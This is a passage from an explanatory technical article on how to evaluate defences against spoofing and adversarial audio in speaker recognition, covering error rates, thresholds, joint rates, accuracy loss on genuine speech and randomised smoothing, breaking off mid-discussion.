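# Evaluating Defences for Speaker Recognition: Error Rates, Accuracy Loss, Computation and Memory

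## Speaker recognition, the attacks on it and the defences under test

Speaker recognition is the automatic recognition of people by their voices. The field began in the mid-20th century with hand-designed acoustic measurements and simple statistical models, but deep neural networks have replaced most of these methods over the past decade. Banks use speaker recognition to confirm who is calling, and phones, voice assistants and cars use it to limit whose commands they carry out. In the 1990s, researchers got past early systems simply by playing back a recording of the legitimate user (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*).

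Attackers have better tools now, and engineers have responded with a range of defences. A defence has to stop attacks while letting the system accept the rightful user, tell similar voices apart and answer quickly on the available hardware. An evaluation therefore has to measure how a defence affects accuracy and speed as well as how well it blocks attacks, since a system that rejected everybody would block them all. Both kinds of measurement start from how the system reaches a decision.

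### From a recording to a decision

Suppose a customer phones her bank and speaks a sentence or two. She enrolled some months earlier by giving the bank several samples of her voice, from which its system computed and stored a reference embedding. An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that a neural network computes from a recording. Engineers train the network on a large collection of voices until recordings of one person yield similar lists and recordings of different people yield dissimilar ones.

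The system processes her new call in the same way. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical system, which first filters out background noise and frequencies above the range of the human voice. It then reduces the waveform to features, commonly the energy in a set of frequency bands over short slices of time. Newer systems often take their features from a large pretrained speech model such as WavLM instead, according to *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In both cases, a network turns the features into an embedding, which the system compares with the stored one.

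The comparison yields a similarity score, commonly the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The system accepts the speaker if the score is at least τ, a threshold the operator has fixed beforehand, and otherwise rejects them (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*). If the bank sets its threshold at 0.60, the system accepts the customer when she scores 0.63 but rejects her when a cold or a bad line lowers her score to 0.58.

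(A few recent systems work differently. They feed the audio to a large language model and ask it whether the two voices match. Kamel and colleagues say that these now rival the conventional design on some short recordings, but the attacks and defences below mostly assume an embedding and a score.)

### Verification, identification and trials

In speaker verification, the system checks whether a speaker, such as the bank's customer, is who they claim to be. In speaker identification, the speaker makes no claim, and the system works out which of several enrolled people is talking. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, distinguish two versions of identification. A closed-set system always names the enrolled speaker with the highest score, even if the voice belongs to a stranger. An open-set system names that speaker only if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise rejects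 the recording.

Closed-set identification has no threshold and always names an enrolled person, so it is usually measured by accuracy, the share of recordings for which the system gives the right name. Accuracy is a poor measure for verification, because if 99 of every 100 attempts came from impostors, a system that rejected everyone would score 99%. Open-set identification needs both accuracy and the error rates used for verification, because the system can reject an enrolled person, accept a stranger, or mistake one enrolled person for another.

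A verification test consists of trials. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024), which has run open evaluations of speaker recognition since 1996, defines a trial as one test recording paired with one person's enrolment data. It is a target trial if that person is the speaker in the test recording, and a non-target trial if the speaker is someone else.

Some systems also check a passphrase, which adds more ways to fail. The evaluation plan of the *Text-dependent Speaker Verification (TdSV) Challenge 2024* (2024) lists four trial types: the right person with the right phrase, the right person with the wrong phrase, an impostor with the right phrase, and an impostor with the wrong phrase. The system should accept only the first. If a tester pools the other three into one error rate, a system that detects wrong phrases well but wrong voices poorly can look better than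 it is, so any false acceptance rate should be reported with the trial types it includes.

### Two error rates and a threshold

The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of trials that should fail but pass. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of target trials that should pass but fail. Suppose a tester runs ten trials and gets these invented scores:

- target trials: 0.82, 0.74, 0.63, 0.51, 0.38
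- non-target trials: 0.57, 0.44, 0.33, 0.21, 0.12

The two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. Raising the threshold lets in fewer impostors and turns away more customers.

| Threshold | Non-target trials accepted (FAR) | Target trials rejected (FRR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.35 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.48 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
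| 0.60 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

At a threshold of 0.48, the two error rates are both 20%, which is the system's equal error rate (EER). A lower EER is better. Researchers like the measure because it summarises a system's errors in one number without requiring them to choose a threshold.

A bank doesn't get to skip the choice, though, and it would rarely pick the EER threshold. A customer whom the system wrongly rejects can repeat the sentence or answer a security question. An impostor whom it wrongly accepts may empty the account. NIST gives much the same reason in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* of July 2025: operators usually favour few false matches, because a second attempt or another login method can repair a false rejection. The guidelines require at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons and recommend a false rejection rate below 5%, a ratio of 500 to one. (They also forbid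 voice comparison outright, so those figures apply to other biometrics, such as faces and fingerprints.)

Phone makers also accept more false rejections in order to reduce false acceptances. In 2021 the voice-biometrics vendor ID R&D announced a FAR of 0.01% at an FRR of 5% for unlocking devices, according to Biometric Update's *Third party test shows ID R&D leap forward in voice biometrics accuracy*. The figures come from the vendor's own account of third-party testing and are five years old, but the choice of operating point is typical. A smart speaker that only picks whose playlist to start might reasonably allow more false acceptances to reduce false rejections. The right balance depends on how often each kind of trial occurs and how serious each error is, which a detection cost function makes explicit.

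A second problem with the EER is that the tester finds its threshold after the test, using the true answers. A deployed system has to use an operating threshold fixed in advance. If the scores then drift because of a new microphone or a new defence, the EER can stay the same while the system's real error rates get much worse. Adding 0.15 to every score in the list above leaves the EER at 20% but raises the FAR at a threshold of 0.60 from 0% to 20%.

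A plain FAR usually measures how often a system accepts impostors who aren't trying to pass as the user. Tom's Hardware's *Android P Will Encourage OEMs to Adopt Stronger Biometric Systems*, for example, explains a FAR of 1 in 50,000 as one random fingerprint in 50,000 unlocking the phone. SecureIDNews's *Biometrics in Android P operating system graded on new measures of security* reports that Google's Android security team decided FAR and FRR alone were inadequate for this reason, and added separate acceptance rates for spoofs and for deliberate impostors.

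### Spoofing and adversarial audio

A spoofing attack presents the system with speech that passes for the claimed person's live voice. The attacker may replay a recording of that person, use software to synthesise new sentences in their voice, or convert another speaker's voice into it. The system measures resemblance to the enrolled speaker, which all three methods imitate, so a good spoof can score highly even if the attacker knows nothing about the system. Kamel and colleagues judge synthetic speech the more mature threat for that reason, and because voice cloning now needs seconds of sample audio rather than hours. They also cite large frauds, including the 25 million dollars that the engineering firm Arup lost in 2024 after a video call with fabricated executives. These cases are limited evidence of the threat to speaker recognition because they show people being deceived, not automated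 verifiers.

Adversarial audio is a recording with a small perturbation, which the attacker computes to move the system's score across the threshold. It need not sound like the victim. The perturbation can get an impostor accepted or the rightful user rejected. Bai and colleagues report that effective attacks often keep a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels, meaning that the speech has over a thousand times the power of the perturbation, and a listener hears nothing wrong. The attacker may know the model's internals (a white-box attack) or see only its outputs (a black-box attack). In 2019 Chen and colleagues reached a 99% success rate in the black-box setting against both open-source systems and a commercial one.

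The evidence is less settled on how well such attacks work when played through a loudspeaker in a real room. Kamel and colleagues write that the attacks often fail when played aloud. Wang and colleagues, who designed attacks for playback, still measured success rates of at least 33.5%. The two positions are compatible because playback disrupts ordinary perturbations more than those designed for it. The risk therefore differs between a bank that accepts audio over a phone line and a door lock with a microphone. Attackers can also combine the two families of attack by adding a perturbation to synthetic speech so that it deceives both the verifier and the spoofing detector.

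### Where the defences act

Four kinds of defence intervene at different places along the path from recording to decision, and the place largely determines the price.

| Defence | Can it reject a genuine user? | Does it change the speaker score? | Does it add work at recognition time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure | Yes, through a false alarm | No, unless designers merge its score with the speaker score | Yes, usually a second model |
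| Adversarial-example detector | Yes, through a false alarm | No, the decision still uses the original score | Yes, often a purifier and a second scoring |
| Purifier | Indirectly, by lowering the user's score | Yes, on every recording | Yes, on every recording |
| Adversarial training | Indirectly, by altering the model | Yes, on every recording | No |

A countermeasure is a detector that separates genuine speech from spoofed speech by looking for traces of a loudspeaker or a synthesiser. It has its own score and threshold, so the bank's customer must now pass two checks. Even if the verifier recognises her, the countermeasure can still misclassify speech from her tinny headset as a replay.

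Adversarial-example detectors sit in the same position but look for perturbations. In the mainstream design, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the system scores the recording, passes it through a purification module, scores it again and raises an alarm if the two scores differ too much. This works because cleaning barely changes the speaker score of a genuine recording, but destroys the perturbation in an adversarial one and so changes its score sharply. The design requires cleaning and a second run of the verifier for every caller, though nearly all callers are honest. Wang and colleagues built a detector that skips the double scoring and reached an EER of 11.2% on their own large dataset, better than the methods they compared it with. At the threshold that gives this EER, the detector would stop about one genuine recording in nine. A deployed system would need a stricter limit on false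 alarms, which would let more attacks through.

Purifiers process each recording before recognition to remove the perturbation or drown it out, using filters, added noise, audio codecs or generative models. They make no accept-or-reject decision. One popular approach uses a diffusion model, which adds noise and then removes it over many steps. Bai and colleagues found that adding the noise provides most of the protection, and built a purifier that skips the slow removal. The added computation can therefore vary a great deal within one family of defences. They also count it as an advantage that purifiers need no threshold calibration. This is true of the purifier itself, but the verifier's operating threshold was set before the purifier was added. If purified speech scores a little lower, more customers will fall below that threshold, so this has to be checked.

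Adversarial training changes the recognition model. Engineers generate adversarial recordings, add them to the training data and retrain the model so that it learns to give the right answer despite the perturbation. The retrained system runs exactly as fast as before, but the training takes extra work. Bai and colleagues point out that each target model needs its own adversarial examples and its own retraining. A retrained network also produces different embeddings, so an operator would have to recompute the stored references and set the threshold again.

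### An early attempt at common criteria

In a 2022 survey, Lan and colleagues made an early attempt to set out how such different defences could be compared, proposing six measures of effectiveness. Defence time is how long the defence takes to detect or purify one recording. Detection accuracy is the share of adversarial recordings that the defence classifies correctly. The other four measure the recognition system with and without the defence. They are recognition accuracy, the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the EER. In verification, false positives are false acceptances and false negatives are false rejections.

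They also added generality, the range of attacks that a defence can resist. They rated it high if the defence does not rely on a particular attack, medium if it learns from one attack but also works against others, and low if it stops only the attack it learned from.

They then applied the criteria to seven defence papers, one of which proposed two methods. The results look like this:

| Defence | What the figures measure | No attack | Under attack | Attack with defence |
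|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularisation | EER | 4.87% | 11.89% | 8.31% |
| Adversarial training | Accuracy of a countermeasure | 99.99% | 37.06% | 98.60% |
| Spatial smoothing | Accuracy of a countermeasure | 99.99% | 48.32% | 93.95% |
| Separate detection network | EER, then detection accuracy | 5.97% | 39.87% | 99.83% detected |
| Voting among neighbouring samples | FAR / FRR | 2.24% / 2.56% | 71.83% / 74.92% | 10.66% / 24.68% |
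| Resynthesis with a neural vocoder | EER, then detection accuracy | 2.88% | 99.33% | 99.76% detected |
| Adversarial separation network | EER | 0.89% | 13.81% | 3.62% |
| Cascaded self-supervised models | EER | 8.87% | 66.02% | 22.94% |

It is tempting to rank these, and it can't be done. The papers attacked different systems with different methods and then reported different quantities; Lan and colleagues say so themselves, and call for uniform metrics. Two of the rows even change measure halfway, starting with the errors of the verifier and ending with the successes of a detector. (The error rates under attack are also computed on adversarial trials, so they are not the same quantity as the ordinary EER.)

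None of the seven papers discussed how long a defence takes to run. This is a serious omission for the voting method, which scores a set of randomly chosen neighbours of each recording and so runs the verifier many times per caller. Only two of the seven considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows about the defence and plans around it. Against the self-supervised models, an attacker with that knowledge raised the EER from 22.94% to 40.69%.

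The criteria have gaps. Detection accuracy, as Lan and colleagues define it, is measured only on adversarial recordings, so a detector that flagged every caller would score 100%. Their comparison omits memory use and has no column for how the defended system performs on ordinary speech with no attack, which is what nearly all customers will experience, although they mention in passing that the self-supervised models harmed clean recordings. The "high" ratings for generality are based on the design of the defence rather than on tests, and each of the four methods that received one had been tested against only one kind of attack.

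At least some later evaluations are more thorough. A single paper by Bai and colleagues reports processing speed, the effect on genuine speech and results against attackers who know the defence.

### What an evaluation must answer

For someone who has to choose a defence, say the bank, the useful questions are fairly concrete:

- At the operating threshold the system will really use, how many attacks still get through, and which kinds of attack did the tester count?
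- How many genuine customers does the defended system turn away whom the undefended one would have accepted?
- Does it still tell two similar voices apart when nobody is attacking?
- How much delay, arithmetic and memory does the defence add, and on what hardware?
- What happens when the attack is new, or when the attacker has studied the defence?
- Were there enough trials to support the error rates claimed, particularly the very small ones?
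- Given how rare attacks are among the bank's calls, and what a theft and a locked-out customer each cost, is the system better off with the defence than without it?

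## Counting errors when some of the audio is adversarial

An ordinary verification test has two kinds of trial, target and non-target. Once some of the recordings carry adversarial perturbations, there are four:

- genuine target: the bank's customer speaks, and nobody has altered the recording
- genuine non-target: somebody else speaks, and nobody has altered the recording
- adversarial target: the customer speaks, but an attacker has added a perturbation that lowers her score
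- adversarial non-target: somebody else speaks, and the attacker's perturbation raises the score

The adversarial target trial may seem odd, because the attacker gains only the customer's exclusion and has to tamper with her audio on its way to the verifier to achieve it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on GMM I-Vector Based Speaker Verification Systems*, cared more about false acceptances because plain random noise can also make a system reject its rightful user. A rise in false rejections is therefore weak evidence that the system is vulnerable to adversarial attacks in particular.

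Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness for Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning*, found no common way of counting errors across these trials and proposed one. They were partly correcting themselves, since an earlier paper of theirs had, in their words, "simply and crudely" used the EER. If s is the verifier's score for a trial and τ its operating threshold, the basic measures are these:

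| Measure | Errors counted | Divided by the number of |
|---|---|---|
| GenFAR | Genuine non-target trials with s ≥ τ | Genuine non-target trials |
| GenFRR | Genuine target trials with s < τ | Genuine target trials |
| AdvFAR | Adversarial non-target trials with s ≥ τ | Adversarial non-target trials |
| AdvFRR | Adversarial target trials with s < τ | Adversarial target trials |

GenEER is the error rate at the threshold where GenFAR equals GenFRR. Wu and colleagues use that threshold, τ, to compute AdvFAR and AdvFRR as well, so the tester does not adjust it to suit the attacks.

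### Why the threshold comes from genuine speech

The people who set up a system usually don't know what attacks are coming, so they can tune it only on ordinary speech. A tester who tunes it on the attacks is measuring a system that nobody could have deployed.

In the earlier example of ten invented trials, the EER threshold was 0.48. The target scores are still 0.82, 0.74, 0.63, 0.51 and 0.38, but an attacker's perturbations have raised every non-target score by 0.25, to 0.82, 0.69, 0.58, 0.46 and 0.37. At 0.48 the system accepts three of these five, so AdvFAR is 60%. If the tester instead computes a new EER from the target scores and the raised scores, the threshold rises to 0.60 and both error rates are 40%, which makes the attack look milder than it was. The new threshold would also reject two in five customers instead of one.

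Re-tuning can exaggerate an attack too. Li and colleagues attacked an i-vector system, a type of verifier that uses a statistical model where newer ones use a neural network, and reported both the FAR and a recomputed EER:

| Size of perturbation | FAR | EER recomputed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.20% | 7.20% |
| 0.3 | 82.91% | 81.78% |
| 1 | 96.87% | 97.64% |
| 5 | 18.14% | 50.25% |
| 10 | 16.65% | 50.72% |

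The two columns agree while the perturbation is small. At size 5 they part company, with an EER of about 50% although only 18% of the impostors get in. Li and colleagues suggest that so large a perturbation has stopped working as an attack and become ordinary noise. Noise does little for an impostor, but it drags down the scores of rightful users until the system can hardly separate the two groups, and an EER of 50% is what guessing would give. Anyone who saw only the EER would take this for a fairly successful impersonation attack. (Li and colleagues don't state the threshold behind the FAR column. It equals the EER when there is no attack, which implies that they fixed it there.)

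Wu and colleagues' procedure still has a weakness, because they find τ on the same genuine trials they use to calculate GenEER. *Voting for the right answer* (2021) describes a stricter procedure, in which the tester finds the threshold on a development set of trials and reports FAR and FRR on a separate evaluation set.

### Nine reconstruction models in a row

Wu and colleagues tried their measures on a purifier made of self-supervised models, which are networks that learn from unlabelled data. They converted 2,442 hours of speech from 6,112 people into acoustic features, then damaged the features by blanking out or swapping blocks of time, blanking out neighbouring feature channels, and adding random noise. They trained a network to restore the original features. The training data included no adversarial recordings, but the researchers hoped the network would also repair adversarial perturbations.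 Attack success fell as they chained more copies of the network together, and they settled on nine identical copies in front of the verifier.

The verifier was an x-vector system, an early design with neural embeddings. The attack changed the input in five small steps, each in the direction that moved the score most. The attacker knew everything about the verifier and nothing about the purifier. The perturbation went straight into the features, which spared the attacker the work of producing a sound with those features. On the complete set of test trials, the results were:

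| | GenEER | AdvFAR | AdvFRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 5.93% | 66.21% | 78.98% |
| With nine reconstruction models | 10.52% | 26.17% | 24.28% |

The purifier removed about three fifths of the successful impersonations and more than two thirds of the successful lockouts, but a quarter of the attacks still worked and the ordinary error rates nearly doubled. The four verifiers that Bai and colleagues attacked in 2026 had EERs between 0.20% and 1.25% on genuine speech before any defence. The system here started at 5.93%, so its results are a poor guide to today's error rates, though they remain a good example of how to count errors.

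It also shows why one number won't do. Wu and colleagues compared several defences on a random subset of 1,000 trials, which is too few for fine distinctions, but some of the differences are large:

| Defence for the x-vector system | GenEER | AdvFAR | AdvFRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.59% | 67.29% | 82.25% |
| Mean filter | 25.80% | 28.07% | 27.71% |
| One model, trained only on blanked channels | 19.50% | 7.43% | 61.90% |
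| Nine models, trained on all three kinds of damage | 11.29% | 26.21% | 27.06% |

The single model has by far the lowest AdvFAR, but it rejects 62% of the customers whose audio an attacker has altered and about a fifth of those whose audio is unaltered. It also accepts ordinary impostors more often than adversarial ones (19.50% against 7.43%), so an attacker would have a better chance with unaltered speech. The mean filter, which averages neighbouring values, comes close to the nine models on both adversarial measures. It makes more than twice as many mistakes as they do on genuine speech, but this shows up only in GenEER.

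### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector needs its own measures because it classifies recordings by whether somebody has tampered with them, not by who is speaking. Wu and colleagues built one from the same reconstruction models. The usual design compares one score before cleaning with one after. This system scores a recording as it arrives, then again after it has passed through one model, two models, and so on. It then computes a measure of the scores' spread, d, and raises an alarm if d reaches a detection threshold, t.

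The detector's FAR is the fraction of all adversarial trials, target and non-target together, that it misses (d < t). Its FRR is the fraction of genuine trials that it wrongly flags as adversarial (d ≥ t). Its EER is the value of both rates at the threshold t where they are equal. Against the five-step attack, the EER was 16.9% for the x-vector system and 21.2% for the r-vector system, a second verifier that uses a different network.

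The two thresholds are set inconsistently. Wu and colleagues fix the verifier's threshold on genuine speech because designers can't foresee the attacks, but finding the threshold t that gives the detector's EER requires example attacks. The detector's EER is fine for ranking detectors on a shared test set, but it is an optimistic forecast of the error rate a bank would see unless the bank's attackers resemble the tester's.

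The names of the error rates also differ between papers. Wang and colleagues, in the 2025 study whose detector reached an EER of 11.2%, use FAR for genuine recordings that the detector flags and FRR for attacks that it misses, which is the reverse of Wu and colleagues' usage. Their overall FAR of 11.3% is therefore a rate of false alarms. It averages two very different results, since the detector flagged 2.6% of the genuine recordings in a collection of audiobooks but 19.9% of those in a collection of noisier YouTube clips. Terms such as "missed attacks" and "false alarms" would avoid the confusion over names.

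### Two right answers for one recording

Suppose the customer phones her bank and an attacker has added a perturbation to her speech to get her rejected. A purifier should clean the recording so that the system accepts her, since she is who she claims to be, whereas a detector should raise the alarm so that the system rejects the recording. Both policies are reasonable, but rejecting this recording counts as a success for the detector and an error for the purifier.

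This matters for the joint rates, with which Wu and colleagues summarise a system that receives genuine and adversarial audio mixed together. Each rate is the number of errors divided by all trials of the kinds listed:

| Rate | Trials included | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Joint FAR, purifier | Genuine non-target, adversarial non-target | s ≥ τ |
| Joint FRR, purifier | Genuine target, adversarial target | s < τ |
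| Joint FAR, detector | Genuine non-target, adversarial non-target, adversarial target | s ≥ τ and d < t |
| Joint FRR, detector | Genuine target only | s < τ or d ≥ t |

When a system includes a detector, it accepts a recording only if the recording passes both the detector and the speaker check, and rejects it if it fails either. This is why the condition for acceptance uses "and" and the condition for rejection uses "or".

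The r-vector system without any defence shows how much the choice of rules matters. Under the five-step attack, Wu and colleagues give it a joint FAR of 40.52% and a joint FRR of 36.58% by the purifier's rules. By the detector's rules the same system has a joint FAR of 39.08% and a joint FRR of only 8.87%. The system and the attack are identical in both cases. But the undefended verifier rejected 64.29% of the adversarial target trials, and those rejections are errors under the purifier's rules and correct decisions under the detector's. (The remaining 35.71% go the other way, from correct acceptances to false ones.)

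The joint rates of the two defences shouldn't be compared directly, because they count different trials. With the nine-model purifier, the r-vector system had a joint FAR of 17.75% and a joint FRR of 18.72%. With the detector, it had a joint FAR of 10.01% and a joint FRR of 24.24%. The purifier's FRR includes customers under attack, whose trials are harder, and the detector's doesn't. On genuine target trials alone, the purifier's FRR was about 14.6%, so the detector's was nearly ten points higher, compared with a gap of roughly six points between the joint rates. The published figures don't allow a similar correction for false acceptances. A tester comparing a purifier with a detector should report the acceptance rate for each of the four kinds of trial, so that readers can decide which acceptances are errors.

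### How common attacks have to be

A joint rate also depends on the mix of trials. Wu and colleagues mostly combined genuine and adversarial trials in equal numbers, which suits an experiment, but few banks can expect half of their impostors to arrive with computed perturbations. For a purifier, other mixtures take one line of arithmetic. If a is the attack share among non-target trials, then

joint FAR = (1 − a) × GenFAR + a × AdvFAR

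The sum is valid only if GenFAR and AdvFAR come from the same threshold, and the r-vector results indicate that they do. With the nine models in place, GenEER was 14.59% and AdvFAR was 20.82% on the 1,000-trial subset. Their average is 17.7%, close to the published joint FAR of 17.75%. The same calculation for false rejections gives 18.7%, and the published figure is 18.72%. The agreement in both error rates also indicates that Wu and colleagues set a new threshold for the defended system using purified genuine speech, as an operator would have to do.

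For the x-vector system on the complete trials, GenFAR at the threshold equals GenEER, so the sum starts from 5.93% and 66.21% without the purifier, and from 10.52% and 26.17% with it:

| Attack share among non-target trials | Joint FAR, verifier alone | Joint FAR, with purifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| 1% | 6.5% | 10.7% |
| 5% | 8.9% | 11.3% |
| 10% | 12.0% | 12.1% |
| 20% | 18.0% | 13.7% |
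| 50% | 36.1% | 18.3% |

In the equal mix the purifier halves the joint FAR. At a 1% attack share it makes the system less secure overall, because the extra ordinary impostors whom it lets through outnumber the attackers whom it stops. The break-even share is the purifier's added error on genuine trials divided by that error plus its saving on adversarial ones:

(10.52 − 5.93) ÷ [(10.52 − 5.93) + (66.21 − 26.17)] = 4.59 ÷ 44.63 ≈ 10.3%

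Wu and colleagues found something similar when they varied the ratio of genuine to adversarial trials. Their plot for the r-vector system shows the undefended verifier with a lower joint FRR than the purified one once genuine trials outnumber adversarial ones by about eight to one, an attack share of 11%. The formula gives 11.4% with their complete-trial figures for that system. Traditional filters such as the mean filter lost their advantage at a much lower ratio, about two to one.

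The break-even share depends on how the verifier is trained, as well as on the purifier. When Wu and colleagues retrained the verifier for a few rounds on a mixture of original and purified speech, the x-vector GenEER with nine models fell from 11.29% to 8.29%, and they report that the purifier worked as well as before against attacks. Assuming AdvFAR stayed at 26.21%, the break-even share drops to about 4%.

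The calculation makes fairly strong assumptions. It assumes that both systems operate at their EER thresholds, and a stricter threshold would change all four rates. It also assumes that every attacker uses the same five-step method and doesn't know about the purifier. An attacker who did would succeed more often. Finally, it treats letting in a casual impostor as just as bad as letting in a determined attacker, and weighting these errors differently would move the break-even point.

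The attack share here is also a share of impostor attempts, not of all calls. A bank could have very few attacks and still be above 10%, if most impostors use adversarial audio. If a bank receives 100,000 calls, 99,900 might come from rightful customers and 100 from impostors, half of them using adversarial audio. By joint FAR the purifier is clearly worth having, since the system lets in about 18 impostors instead of 36. But joint FAR doesn't count rejected customers. At the x-vector system's rates, the verifier alone would reject about 5,900 customers and the defended system about 10,500, or some 250 extra rejections for every additional impostor stopped. Whether the purifier is worth using therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

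### What recent detection studies report

Later studies use parts of this scheme but leave out the joint rates. *LMD* (2022) defines the detector's EER in the same notation and adds a detection success rate, the share of attacks that the detector catches at a given false alarm rate.

*MDD* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also reports a detection rate. Its detector hides patches of a recording's spectrogram (a map of its energy over time and frequency), adds noise, and uses a diffusion model to rebuild the speech with the help of a transcript. It then compares the scores before and after in the usual way. The researchers set the alarm threshold using only genuine recordings, so that the detector would flag at most a chosen share of them. The best version caught 96.9% of 1,000 adversarial recordings with false alarms limited to 5%, and 98.0% with the limit at 10%. In Wu and colleagues' terms,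 the researchers fixed the detector's FRR and reported one minus its FAR. This avoids the inconsistency in the detector's EER, because the threshold no longer depends on the attacks.

The study also tested using the rebuilt speech for the system's decision, as a purifier would. The EER on genuine speech, equivalent to GenEER, rose from 1.4% to 4.0%. The EER between genuine target trials and adversarial non-target trials fell from 73.2% to 18.0%. The threshold was re-tuned for this second comparison, so the result doesn't show how many attackers would get past a threshold set beforehand. The study gives no AdvFAR, AdvFRR or joint rates.

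The July 2026 paper by Bai and colleagues lowers the limit on false alarms to 1%, again with thresholds set from genuine trials only. Their best purifier, used as a detector, caught 96.60% of the attacks, and adding random noise of a fixed strength caught 94.55%. To test how well the purifiers remove attacks, they used two measures that can't be compared with each other. For the black-box attack, which aims at a fixed verification threshold, they report its success rate, in effect an AdvFAR. It fell from 76.60% to 3.40% with the one-step version of their purifier. For the white-box attacks, they report EERs on adversarial trials. The EER for one verifier, ResNet, is 0.70% after purification, lower than the 1.00% on genuine speech. The two figures may rest on different thresholds, so they don't show that the attack improved the system.

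When attacks are rare, a lower limit on the false alarm rate can greatly reduce the share of alarms that are false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calls are adversarial. With the limit at 5%, a detector that catches 96.9% of attacks finds about 97 of them but also flags up to 495 genuine calls, so five in six alarms may be false. With the limit at 1% and a detection rate of 96.60%, it still finds about 97 attacks but flags at most 99 genuine calls.

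The detection rate alone doesn't give the share of attackers who get in, because an attacker whom the detector misses still has to pass the verifier. A bank can't calculate that share by multiplying the two failure rates either, because they probably aren't independent. These detectors rely on a change in score, so the perturbations they miss may often be ones that had little effect on the verifier. If so, the true joint FAR would be lower than the product of the two rates, but finding out requires running both checks on the same trials.

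## Accuracy lost on genuine speech

Wu and colleagues' purifier nearly doubled the ordinary error rates, so it was worth using only if at least about one impostor attempt in ten used adversarial audio. Any defence can raise error rates in this way, though the cause depends on the defence, and genuine callers are affected even when nobody is attacking.

A detector reduces accuracy on genuine speech through false alarms, which turn away a bank's customer even when the verifier recognises her. A purifier can't fully separate a perturbation from the fine detail of a voice, so it removes some of both. The customer's recording then matches her own reference less closely, and it may match other people's more closely. Adversarial training moves the model's boundaries between speakers, because engineers train the model to give the same answer for a recording and for everything within a small distance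 of it. If recordings of two people are closer together than twice that distance, no model can do this for both and still tell them apart.

### Running the same trials twice

To measure the loss, a tester scores the same genuine trials without the defence and then with it. The trials should be the same because the loss is often below one percentage point, and accuracy could easily differ by more than that between two sets of recordings. The tester should also report whether the enrolment recordings went through the defence, since a processed test recording may match a processed enrolment recording better than an unprocessed one.

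The results to report are the change in FRR at a fixed FAR, the change in EER and, for an identification system, the change in accuracy. It also helps to count the trials that switched in each direction. If, out of 1,000 customers, the system now rejects 30 whom it used to accept and accepts 10 whom it used to reject, the FRR rises by only two percentage points, even though the defence has caused 30 new rejections.

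If a verifier rejects 5% of customers' recordings and a detector flags 1%, together they will reject between 5% and 6%, depending on how many recordings fail both.

Some of the change may be due to chance. *Input Representation, Not Model Size or Pretraining Scale, Shapes Speaker Verification Robustness* (2026), which studies damaged recordings rather than defences, resampled speakers with replacement 2,000 times and recomputed the error rates each time. It resampled speakers rather than individual recordings because one person's recordings tend to succeed or fail together.

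The EER alone can mislead badly. Suppose a tester has 10,000 target trials and 10,000 non-target trials, and the bank wants a FAR of 0.1%, which allows ten impostors through. The figures here are invented:

| | EER | Threshold for a FAR of 0.1% | Customers rejected at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without purifier | 2.0% | 0.55 | 500 (5%) |
| With purifier | 2.2% | 0.62 | 1,400 (14%) |

Going by the EER, the purifier causes 20 more customers in 10,000 to be wrongly rejected, but at the bank's strict threshold it causes 900 more. The purifier has made a few dozen pairs of similar voices even more similar. This barely changes the EER, which depends on the region where genuine and impostor scores overlap. However, the strict threshold depends on the ten highest impostor scores, so it rises into the range where many customers score.

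### Keeping the threshold or setting a new one

The 14% assumes that the bank recalibrates, which means choosing a new threshold after it installs the purifier. It could also leave the threshold alone:

| | Threshold | FAR | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without purifier | 0.55 | 0.1% | 5% |
| With purifier, old threshold | 0.55 | 0.4% | 6% |
| With purifier, recalibrated | 0.62 | 0.1% | 14% |

At the old threshold, the purifier barely changes how often customers are rejected, but four times as many impostors get in. A tester who reported only the FRR would miss this. Another purifier might lower everyone's scores, and the old threshold would then reject more customers and admit fewer impostors.

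The result at the old threshold shows how the system performs if the defence is installed without recalibration. It combines a general shift in the scores, which a new threshold can correct, and a reduced ability to tell speakers apart, which it cannot. Recalibrating to the same FAR isolates the second effect. The operator should recalibrate on genuine recordings that have passed through the defence and are not in the test set.

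The verification EERs below are all recalibrated results, because an EER is always computed at a new threshold. An operator therefore can't use them to work out what would happen at the old threshold or at a strict one.

### Randomised smoothing and the strength of a defence

Most defences have a setting for strength, such as the amount of noise or the size of the perturbations used in training. A result at a single setting is of limited use, because a weaker setting might have stopped as many attacks with less loss of accuracy on genuine speech. The tester should try a range of values and measure accuracy on both genuine and attacked speech at each one.

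Randomised smoothing makes a good example because its strength is a single number. The system makes many copies of a recording x, adds fresh random noise n to each, asks the recogniser g to name the speaker in every copy, and takes the most frequent answer:

g′(x) = the speaker c for whom P(g(x + n) = c) is largest, where n ~ N(0, σ²I)

The attacker has fitted the perturbation to one exact waveform, and louder noise tends to drown it. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise. As *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) showed with images, raising σ buys resistance to larger perturbations at the expense of accuracy. (The method can also give a mathematical guarantee, which belongs with the discussion of unfamiliar attacks.)

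*Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) is an early and unusually thorough test of defences for speaker recognition. Its main task was closed-set identification of 40 people reading audiobooks, with about four minutes of enrolment speech per person and 1,283 test recordings. The smoothing defence used a single noisy copy of each recording because more copies brought no improvement, so in practice it amounts to adding noise.

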